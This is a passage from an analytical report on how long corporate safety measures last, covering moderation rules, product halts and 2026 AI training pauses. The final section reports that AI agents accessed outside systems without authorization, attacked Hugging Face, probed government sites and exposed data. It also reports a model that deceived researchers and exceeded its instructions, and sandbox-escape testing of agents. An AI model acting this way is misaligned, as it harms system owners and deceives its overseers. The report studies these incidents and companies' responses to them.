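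Forgetting does not explain everything either. The consumer login system had never had automated key replacement, so Microsoft could not have lost that precaution after 2002. Microsoft did stop replacing keys manually, but it did so because of an outage, and there is no evidence that manual replacement began with Gates's drive. The flaw that let a consumer key open business accounts is closer to the mistakes the SDL was meant to prevent, so the old measures may have failed there too.

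Gates had anticipated the problem in 2002, when he wrote that Microsoft must keep improving security "as threats evolve". To keep this promise, Microsoft had to extend its protections to new services and replace old systems, as well as preserving its 2002 procedures. In this case, it was already using a better method for its business customers.

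## Content rules and product bans after scandals

Microsoft never withdrew its promise to put security first, so nobody can say exactly when the company stopped keeping it. It is easier to tell when a rule against a particular kind of post or customer ended, because a company usually has to edit a published text or issue a statement to end one. Social media companies adopted many such rules after the 2016 US election, and more during the pandemic and the 2020 election. Over the same years, Google, Amazon and Facebook set internal rules against some uses of AI.

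### Facebook's fact-checkers and moderators

After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, critics blamed Facebook for spreading false news stories. On 15 December 2016, Facebook announced in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (Mosseri, 2016) that outside fact-checking organizations would review suspicious stories. If they judged a story false, Facebook would mark it as disputed and might show it lower in people's feeds. Users could still share the story after seeing a warning, but nobody could turn it into an advertisement.

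Facebook took longer to hire more people. It had 10,000 people working on safety and security in 2016, according to Facebook (2021), and still had the same number in November 2017. By then, it had found that Russians had used the site to stir up political conflict. That month, it promised to double its safety and security workforce by the end of 2018. CBS News' *Facebook Says Security Is "More Important Than Maximizing Our Profits"* reported that some of the new workers would be contractors. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told investors that the company was spending so much on security that "it will impact our profitability" (Facebook, 2017).

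The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, when newspapers reported that a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. It came too late to have caused the planned doubling of safety and security staff, though it may have contributed to the growth that followed. It also led to the stricter privacy order of 2019. By September 2021, Facebook had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested more than $13 billion in the area since 2016, according to its *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021). Meta's *Preventing election interference* cites a 2023 company report that gives about the same headcount and a total investment of $20 billion. The larger workforce therefore lasted for years after the scandals that prompted it.

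Meta, formerly Facebook, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States before the large staff cuts. It announced the decision on 7 January 2025. *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg cited the political environment after Trump's second victory and a desire to return to "free expression". The programme closed on 7 April, after more than eight years. A Meta executive said there would be "no new fact checks and no fact checkers" from then on (The Star, *Meta to officially abandon fact-checking program in U.S*, 2025).

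Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections. A note appears only if contributors with different political views find it helpful. Whether this is weaker than fact-checking depends partly on what is measured. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. The equivalent figure for X, formerly Twitter, was 20.5%. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old US programme.

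Both claims can be true, because users may be correcting different posts from those professionals would choose. Most contributors have had little published. After a year and a half, Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026) calculates in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor. Notes also carry no penalties, whereas under fact-checking Facebook could demote a disputed story and stop people from advertising it. The new system is therefore clearly weaker in at least one respect, so the end of US fact-checking counts as a reversal.

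Fact-checking has lasted longer in Latin America. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. It said that fact-checking would continue unchanged during the test and gave no date for ending it, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement. Meta's choice not to end the programme everywhere at once suggests that it has not simply lost interest in fact-checking, but it may only be ending the programme later in other countries, since it hopes to make notes the standard everywhere.

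### Rules for an election and a pandemic

On 9 December 2020, the day after a legal deadline for states to settle disputes over their results, YouTube began removing new videos that falsely claimed fraud had changed the result of that year's presidential election (YouTube's *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election*, 2020). The company dropped the rule on 2 June 2023, after nearly 30 months and tens of thousands of removals. Other election rules stayed in force, including the ban on misleading people about how to vote, according to YouTube's *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023).

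The two announcements conflict on what the rules were before the 2020 election. In 2020, YouTube wrote that it already prohibited false claims that fraud had decided earlier presidential elections, but in 2023 it wrote that it had first introduced a rule about past elections in December 2020. If the earlier account is right, YouTube's policy ended up looser than it started, because the 2023 change allowed false fraud claims about all past presidential elections. In the simple decay equation, caution returns to its ordinary level, but a company that reopens a rule can also become less cautious than that.

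Twitter introduced labels for misleading posts about COVID-19 in May 2020. By September 2022, it had suspended about 11,000 accounts for breaking its COVID-19 rules, according to The Daily Beast's *Twitter ditches its COVID misinformation policy*. Elon Musk bought the company that October. Twitter stopped enforcing the rules on 23 November 2022, about 30 months after the labels appeared, according to a one-sentence notice on its *Updating our approach to misleading information*.

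The exact date is less certain than the notice suggests. Twitter made no announcement, and users spotted the change on the evening of 28 November, according to CBS News' *Twitter stops enforcing its COVID misinformation policy*. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found no such notice on a copy of another Twitter page about the policy archived on 26 November, so Twitter seems to have added the notice to that page after the date stated in it. Enforcement may also have weakened earlier, because Musk had already fired more than half of the staff, including moderators, according to DW's *Twitter rolls back policy barring COVID misinformation* (2022).

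Social media companies also banned Trump after his supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook suspended his account on 7 January, Twitter on 8 January and YouTube on 12 January. Twitter called its ban permanent, but it was the shortest of the three. Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, restored the account on 19 November 2022 after polling users, and soon promised a "general amnesty" for other banned accounts. Facebook had set a term of two years, after which it would assess the risk to public safety. It restored Trump's account on 9 February 2023, and YouTube followed on 17 March. A company's announcement can therefore be a poor guide to how long a rule will last, especially if the company may be sold.

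### Bans on selling or using a technology

In 2018, Google faced protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew its contract, and in June of that year it published AI principles, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The principles ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, as Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* reports.

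Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025, after about 80 months. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defended the new principles in a blog post that described a "global competition" for AI leadership (Fortune, *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape*, 2025). They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security" (Fortune, 2025).

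Amazon kept its ban on police use of its face recognition software beyond the planned year. The company announced a one-year moratorium on 10 June 2020, during protests over the murder of George Floyd by a police officer. IBM had announced its withdrawal from general-purpose face recognition two days earlier, according to Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* (2020). On 18 May 2021, Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely (ACLU, 2021). It gave no reason, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021). There was less public pressure for a ban by then than during the 2020 protests.

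Facebook used to recognize people in photos automatically if they had agreed to it. On 2 November 2021, Meta announced that it would shut the system down and delete the facial templates of more than a billion people, as Ortutay (2021) reported in *Facebook is ending its controversial face recognition system*. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators.

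In October 2024, Meta began testing face recognition again, this time to catch fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people regain hijacked accounts. Whether this broke the 2021 commitment is debatable. Meta had said at the time that it was moving towards "narrower forms of personal authentication", a phrase that Bryant quotes in *Facebook to close its facial recognition system*. Account recovery fits that description, but checking advertisements for celebrities does not. Neither use brought back automatic recognition of friends in photos. Deleting the templates made that feature harder to restore, although Meta could make new templates from users' photos, which it still had.

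### How long the rules lasted

Censored measures were still in force when the evidence ended.

| Measure | Start | Reversal | Duration in months | What preceded the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: fact-checking in the US | 15 December 2016 | 7 April 2025 | About 100 | Election; a rival's cheaper system |
| Facebook: fact-checking in Spanish-speaking Latin America | Varies by country | Censored in September 2026 | Unknown | None yet |
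| Facebook: larger safety workforce | After November 2017 | Large cuts to some teams in 2026; total unknown | At least 60 | Cost cutting; AI moderation |
| Google: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | 4 February 2025 | About 80 | Rivals; military market |
| Twitter: COVID-19 rule | May 2020 | 23 November 2022 | About 30 | New owner |
| Amazon: no police use of face recognition | 10 June 2020 | Censored on 18 May 2021 | At least 11 | None known |
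| YouTube: election-fraud rule | 9 December 2020 | 2 June 2023 | About 30 | Election campaign |
| Facebook: Trump ban | 7 January 2021 | 9 February 2023 | 25 | End of fixed term; election campaign |
| Twitter: Trump ban | 8 January 2021 | 19 November 2022 | 22 | New owner |
| YouTube: Trump ban | 12 January 2021 | 17 March 2023 | 26 | Election campaign |
| Meta: no face recognition in photos | 2 November 2021 | Partial return in October 2024 | 35, or censored | New uses |

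Seven of these rules clearly ended, each after at least 22 months, much longer than the few weeks that public interest in a data breach typically lasts. Five of the seven ended after 22 to 30 months, but they are weaker evidence of a typical duration than five unrelated cases would be. All five dated from the pandemic or the disputed 2020 election, and three concerned the same man, so a single political change in 2022 or 2023 could have affected them all.

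Broken promises also get more news coverage than kept ones, so these cases probably understate how long such rules last. For example, the latest dated evidence for Amazon is its May 2021 announcement that it was extending its ban.

### What changed before the rules ended

The table points to five kinds of trigger: a new owner, an election, cost cutting, a move by a rival, and a new market or use. Several often coincide, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

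Twitter is the clearest case of a new owner ending such measures. Musk inherited the COVID-19 rule and the Trump ban when he bought the company, and he disagreed with much of its moderation. Both measures ended within four weeks. The virus was still spreading, and nothing else happened in those weeks that would explain both reversals.

Elections can lead platforms to adopt content rules or drop them. Facebook started fact-checking five weeks after Trump's first victory and announced the end of the US programme two months after his second. Mantzarlis calls the decision "a sop to the Trump administration". Zuckerberg mentioned the new political environment, so the election at least affected the timing. When YouTube dropped its rule about election fraud, it also noted that the 2024 campaigns were under way.

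Rivals affect how much a company gives up by keeping a rule. In 2018, Google's pledge meant giving up one controversial contract and others like it. By 2025, governments wanted more from AI companies, and OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use a year earlier. Meta modeled its replacement for fact-checking on that of X, which had already shown that a large platform could operate without professional fact-checkers. But a rival can also make caution easier, as IBM may have done for Amazon by leaving the face recognition business first.

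Most of these rules stayed in place for years and then ended abruptly, when someone else gained control or the rule became harder to keep, so the reversals don't look like steady decay. This supports the part of the fading view about shifting pressure. It gives less support to the idea that companies simply forget, since Google's pledge and Facebook's fact-checking were both prominent when they ended.

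The rules were also easy to remove. Google could drop its weapons pledge by editing a web page, while undoing BeyondCorp would have taken more work. In the earlier formula, the cost of removal, R, was close to zero, so a rule could end soon after its yearly cost rose above its visible benefit. Part of that benefit was political goodwill, which can disappear after an election.

### Were some of the rules mistakes?

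YouTube's explanation comes closest to a cost-benefit argument. The company conceded that removing videos about election fraud had curbed some misinformation, but said the rule could also restrict political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". If true, that would be a good reason to end the rule. When reporters asked how YouTube had reached this conclusion, a spokesperson referred them to the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023).

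Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta's *Community Notes* adds that the company doesn't think it should be among the "arbiters of truth". Mosseri used the same phrase in 2016, when Facebook gave it as a reason for leaving that judgement to outside fact-checkers. The company used this principle to justify both starting and ending the programme, so the principle can't explain why Meta changed its mind in January 2025. Either new evidence that fact-checkers made too many errors or the election could explain the change.

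Some rules may have ended because they were no longer needed, which is different from a company abandoning a precaution that still is. False claims about the 2020 election result were probably more dangerous in the weeks before Trump left office than in mid-2023, and a rule made for that emergency need not be permanent. Facebook made its decision on Trump's suspension easier to judge by saying in advance that it would assess the risk to public safety after two years. It still made the assessment itself, but critics could compare the decision with the stated test.

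Google defended its reversal differently, with Hassabis and Manyika citing international competition. Their case therefore doesn't depend on whether the 2018 pledge had been a mistake. Someone who thinks AI weapons are as dangerous as they were in 2018 would count the reversal as abandoned caution, while someone who thinks democracies now need such weapons might call it a reasonable response to a new threat, though both would give it the same date.

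### Rules and the people who enforce them

Twitter dismissed moderators before it ended its COVID-19 rule, whereas Meta ended US fact-checking in 2025 and seems to have made the deepest cuts to its moderation teams in 2026. That March, Meta (2026) wrote that it would rely less on outside contractors once more advanced AI consistently performed better than existing methods. In May, it announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them on the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reported that by June, Meta was aiming for AI to do more than 90% of the review work for some types of content by the end of the year.

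That target is for the amount of work, and a company can automate 90% of the work without dismissing 90% of its reviewers. The best evidence about staff comes from employees who spoke to the Guardian in November. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one who described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their members.

Facebook's safety workforce had grown from 10,000 to 40,000. If an increase counts as reversed once half of it is gone, this one would be reversed when the total fell below 25,000. Deep cuts to some teams don't show whether Meta's total has fallen that far.

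A company can employ fewer moderators without becoming less cautious if its software does the job as well. In a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when they act against harmful posts, and find 10% more violations. It also says they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Employees told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and that users have more trouble getting wrongly removed posts restored. Meta's 13% figure is an average, so the systems could still make more mistakes than humans in some languages.

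## How long halts last after accidents and product failures

Most content rules cost a company little from day to day, which helps explain why many lasted for years. A halt is expensive from the start, because the company still pays its engineers while its rivals keep working. Each halt below is measured from the day someone stopped or limited an activity to the day it resumed, even on a smaller scale. The halts lasted from under three weeks to 20 months, and one company closed its programme before the halt ended.

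### Uber's self-driving tests

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. The next day, Uber stopped all testing on public roads, according to the federal investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state a week later. In May, Uber decided to leave Arizona permanently, as Bloomberg's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018) reported.

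Uber's cars returned to the streets of Pittsburgh in July with people driving them, according to Roads & Bridges. The cars began driving themselves again on 20 December, nine months after the halt began and three days after Pennsylvania's approval took effect. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Pennsylvania had suspended testing after the crash, whereas the NTSB describes the nationwide halt as Uber's own precaution. Either way, Uber asked for the state's approval before it resumed.

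Uber's safeguards after the halt included one it had dropped a few months before the crash. Each test car had carried two operators until autumn 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. After the halt, it went back to two operators and limited the cars to 25 mph, although Pennsylvania required a second operator only above that speed.

In November 2019, 11 months after the restart, Uber was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. It had kept a new safety department, a four-hour limit on each operator's time in the driver's seat, and cameras that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away. The cars' built-in emergency braking, which Uber used to switch off during tests, now stayed on. Uber expected to need four to five years to complete a broader safety management system, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the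 self-driving division.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department said that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no set length, and Cruise had to meet the department's requirements to get the permits back.

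The order applied only in California and still allowed Cruise to test there with a safety driver. But Cruise voluntarily took its cars off the streets throughout the United States, according to *GM’s Cruise has removed humans from the driver’s seat* (Mathews, 2024). The company also replaced its leadership and hired a chief safety officer.

Cruise restarted with human-driven cars, which began mapping Phoenix in April 2024 (Cruise, 2024). In May, its cars drove themselves again with a safety driver behind the wheel (Cruise, 2024). By October, some cars in Houston had nobody in the driver's seat, but a safety driver in the passenger seat could stop the car.

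Cruise never resumed paid driverless rides. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the taxis because expanding the business would take too much time and money and competition was increasing. Its rival Waymo had pulled ahead during the halt. But the halt can't fully explain GM's decision, because Cruise had already lost $791 million in the third quarter of 2023, just before the halt. It lost $435 million in the same quarter a year later.

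The halt on driverless rides has no restart date because GM abandoned the business after 13 and a half months. Abandonment counts as a separate outcome rather than a return to the old practice.

### Zoom's 90-day freeze

The video-calling service Zoom gained hundreds of millions of users at the start of the pandemic, and critics soon found serious security weaknesses. On 1 April 2020, the company promised that for 90 days it would release only new features that improved privacy, safety or security. Customers could keep using the service, so the freeze cost Zoom far less than a shutdown would have.

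Zoom (2020) reported the results on 1 July, at the end of the 90 days. The company had released more than 100 safety and privacy features, but some of the work it had promised was unfinished. It had not yet published a report on requests for users' data, and it was still hiring security engineers. It also planned to change its security webinars from weekly to monthly.

Zoom was still paying outsiders to report security flaws in 2021, and its *Year in review* puts the payments at more than $1.8 million. The company also seems to have been adding precautions, since the University of Memphis's *Zoom Extra Security Measures* told staff that year that every meeting would need a passcode or a waiting room.

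In January 2021, the FTC finalized an order against Zoom over allegations that the company had misled customers about security. The order requires Zoom to run a security programme, check software updates for flaws before releasing them, and have outsiders assess the programme every two years. It lasts 20 years, according to JD Supra. Zoom therefore could not have dropped all of its precautions after January 2021, which makes it hard to separate the lasting effects of the freeze from those of the order.

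### Limits on two chatbots

Microsoft restricted its Bing chatbot in February 2023 without taking it offline. Fortune (2023) reported that early users had received strange and sometimes rude replies, and that Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for entertainment. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long conversations could confuse the underlying model. The company limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, then relaxed both limits in steps.

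| Date | Questions per conversation | Questions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| Within a week | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The first increase was small. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quoted Microsoft's promise to look for a responsible way to bring back longer chats. The March increase, which an executive credited to "steady progress" on quality (Digital Trends, 2023), doubled the original limit per conversation, so the restriction was clearly weaker after 19 days. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) and Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported the later increases.

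Microsoft lifted the daily limit for free users of its chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, in January 2024, after 11 months, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). In April 2024, it removed the remaining limits for paying business customers. Microsoft's undated page *Features in Copilot* still lists a limit of 30 questions per conversation for business users without a subscription, who had to pay for unlimited chats. The limit had become a reason to buy a subscription, so its persistence is weak evidence of caution.

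On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users received historically inaccurate pictures, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he hoped the feature would return within a few weeks, but it took six months. In late August, Google announced that the feature would return for paying users, with a new image model and a ban on realistic images of identifiable people and of minors. A year later, Gemini let users edit photos of themselves and their friends, so Google had relaxed at least part of the ban on identifiable people.

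### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March.

The FAA lifted its grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Airlines had to install new software, separate some of the wiring and retrain pilots before flying the planes again. In December 2019, the FAA had publicly criticized Boeing for pursuing an unrealistic return date. European regulators waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the plane only in January 2023, almost four years after the grounding. Since the aircraft and the crashes were the same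 everywhere, these differences depended on the regulators, and in China possibly also on trade disputes with the United States.

A year after the 737 MAX returned to service in the US, airlines still could not legally fly it without the required changes. The FAA had also taken over Boeing's job of giving each new MAX its final safety approval, and did not begin to hand part of that job back until September 2025.

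Regulators can end a halt quickly if the problem is easy to check. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 during a flight. The FAA grounded 171 planes, then approved an inspection procedure that allowed them to return after 18 days.

### Voluntary and imposed halts

| Activity | Who stopped or limited it | Condition for restarting | Length | Safeguards about a year after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
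| Uber: self-driving tests | Uber; Arizona a week later | Safety reviews and Pennsylvania's approval | 9 months | Two operators, 25 mph limit, safety department |
| Cruise: tests with a safety driver | Cruise | Its own safety requirements | About 6 months | Taxi programme had ended |
| Cruise: paid driverless rides | California; Cruise elsewhere | DMV's approval in California; Cruise's own criteria elsewhere | No restart; programme ended after 13½ months | None to observe |
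| Zoom: unrelated new features | Zoom | End of 90 days | 3 months | Payments for reported flaws; FTC order |
| Microsoft: long Bing chats | Microsoft | Its own judgement of quality | 19 days until the limit doubled | Much looser limits |
| Google: Gemini images of people | Google | Its own judgement of accuracy | 6 months | Ban on identifiable people partly relaxed |
| Boeing 737 MAX flights in the US | FAA | Approved repairs and pilot training | 20 months | Repairs and training still mandatory |
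| Boeing 737 MAX 9 flights in the US | FAA | Approved inspections | 18 days | Not comparable: a one-time inspection |

Companies started five of these restrictions themselves and eased or ended them after a median of six months. This figure is very rough because without Uber it would be about four and a half months. The sample also probably misses short halts, since a company that switches off a feature for three days seldom makes the news, so a typical voluntary halt may be much shorter than six months.

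A regulator imposed the longest completed halt, but a crash that kills more than a hundred people would probably lead to a longer halt than a chatbot's rude replies, regardless of who made the decision.

Uber and Cruise are easier to compare because both were developing self-driving cars, and a car from each had seriously harmed a pedestrian. Uber took nine months to resume tests with operators on board, and Cruise took about six. California had never prohibited Cruise from running such tests, so Cruise's halt went well beyond what the state required. Cruise also kept its paid driverless service closed in Texas and Arizona for more than a year, although California's order didn't apply there. This is evidence against the simplest form of the enforcement view, that companies are careful only where someone compels them. However, Cruise may have worried that regulators in other states would act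 if it resumed too soon.

The distinction between voluntary and imposed halts is also less clear than it appears in the table. Uber chose to stop but sought a state's approval to restart, so it did not fully control the length of its halt. Knowing who can approve a restart is more useful for predicting how long a halt will last than knowing who ordered it.

### Fixed terms and conditions

Zoom's freeze is the only one of these halts with a fixed term. Outsiders could easily check it, and it ended on time even though some of the promised work was unfinished. Companies can extend a fixed term, as Amazon did with its face recognition ban, but they have to decide to do so.

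A halt that depends on a repair can last much longer than managers expect. Google took six months to restore a feature that Hassabis had hoped to bring back within weeks. Microsoft's 2002 halt in Windows development also seems to have run longer than expected. But a company that decides for itself whether the problem is fixed can also ease its restrictions quickly, as Microsoft did with Bing.

A company may have to do more than fix the original fault before it ends a halt. Uber later simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018 and found that the car would have braked in time to avoid the woman. It did not resume testing until December, after it had also retrained its operators, reorganized its safety staff and obtained Pennsylvania's approval.

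## The 2026 training pauses after AI agents acted without authorization

The AI training halts of 2026 were much shorter than those at Uber, Cruise or Boeing. OpenAI stopped training its newest models twice, first for two weeks and then for at most 11 days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped part of its training for several weeks. Some of the restrictions they introduced stayed in place when training resumed, and both companies took further steps in the autumn.

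In the incidents that led to these pauses, AI agents in training or testing used outside computer systems without permission, and sometimes broke into them or exposed private data.

### OpenAI's first halt

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July and immediately shut down the service its models used to run code during training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to a more restricted version of the service. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning fell within this period, but its exact dates are unclear. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about when the slowdown had begun. Kahn dates the pause to late July.

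OpenAI did some reinforcement learning during the pause on Astra-class models, its most capable. Most of that work between 20 July and 6 August was meant to test the new safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra's hacking abilities might be "critical", the level at which its own rules call for the strictest protection. It then restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

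Judging by these percentages, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, and total use fell by only about 2%. Unlike the July shutdown, which reduced training overall, the August restriction mostly moved it to other models. A halt of a single model can therefore last for months without slowing the company much. OpenAI similarly wrote that computing power "remains valuable and flexible" under new controls.

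OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had also moved a lot of computing power to monitoring and to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, according to the newsletter thezvi. Altman attributed the slowdown to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore one of several reasons for caution that August. A model's hacking abilities remain a reason for caution for as long as the company uses it, even though memories of an attack may fade.

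The largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned was still on hold on 18 August. Before starting it, the company wanted to train at a smaller scale, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI later gave a date for resuming frontier training in general, but Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) doesn't mention the largest run. It is unclear whether or when that run went ahead, so this pause is a censored case, last known to be in effect at most 29 days after the attack was discovered.

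OpenAI released Astra to customers as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 45 days after it discovered the attack. Little more than two weeks before the release, OpenAI had reported that many research jobs involving the model were still waiting for safer environments. Those restrictions applied to OpenAI's own research, so the release doesn't show that it had lifted them.

### The second halt and a cancelled model

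On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, one of its agents gained limited internet access during a test. OpenAI contained the incident, which was much less serious than the July attack, but the halt that followed was wider than the first. The company stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

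OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing earlier incidents involving US government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Kahn quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that all use of the most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests that the halt began before the announcement. Training resumed on 1 October, so the halt lasted 11 days if it began on the day of the incident and six if it began with the announcement. KSL dates the incident to 2 September, which would make the first figure 29 days.

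Before resuming, OpenAI wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test its systems further. It had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, found previously unknown flaws and fixed them. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, when Reuters reported it, so for three weeks anyone following the company's announcements would have thought that training was still suspended.

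The halt didn't stop OpenAI from releasing finished models. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same week that it announced the halt, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but in testing it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its instructions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

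The Associated Press called this a delay, but Gangwar cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, which fits a cancellation better. If GPT-6.2 took the cancelled model's place, customers waited at most about two months longer for an improved model. The decision was still a loss for OpenAI, which had already trained a model it expected to be a major improvement.

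### Anthropic's halts and its delayed training

Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests run by an outside company. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident involving a Claude model.

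Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed on 31 August that the company had stopped three kinds of work on unreleased models:

- hacking tests by outside organizations
- its own hacking tests, briefly
- reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments, for "several weeks"

Both kinds of hacking test had resumed by 31 August, along with most reinforcement learning. Some high-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards) stayed closed pending manual review, and others pending better monitoring software. Anthropic gave no dates for the halt in training. If it began after the 30 July disclosure, it lasted no more than a month for the environments that had reopened.

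The pauses were a partial change of position for Anthropic. The company had argued that it would not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules, according to Mills and Sabin (2026) in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

Some of the measures Anthropic described on 31 August began before the July reports. In April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs. That spring, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Mills and Sabin describe the reassignment alongside the August halts, so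 a reader could easily mistake it for a response to the July incidents.

OpenAI had also paused some work before the attack on Hugging Face came to light. It wrote in a post dated 20 July that it had stopped using a new long-running model internally after earlier incidents and had rebuilt the model's safeguards.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies needed to slow down. He said the delay would last at least six weeks and was not a response to any specific incident. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over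 safety concerns* (2026).

Unlike the summer halts, this delay affects pretraining, which the later stages of a model's development depend on. A post on the discussion site LessWrong called the delay a pause (StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), but the training had not begun. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started in November.

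It is unclear whether other leading developers also paused. Mills and Sabin named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but that is weak evidence that Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not pause. Companies can pause without telling anyone, and Anthropic disclosed its own training halt only after most of the work had resumed. An analyst should treat the pause lengths for these other developers as missing data, not as zero.

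### The measures and their durations

The table lists the main measures that the two companies took from 20 July. For censored measures, it gives the date of the latest evidence.

| Measure | Start | End or last known status | Scope | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first training halt | Late July | Ended after two weeks | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
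| OpenAI: largest planned run on hold | By 18 August | Censored on 18 August | One reinforcement learning run | More evidence of good behaviour and working safeguards |
| OpenAI: Astra limited to secure environments | 7 August | Censored on 18 August | Research with Astra | Each job resumes once it meets the new standard |
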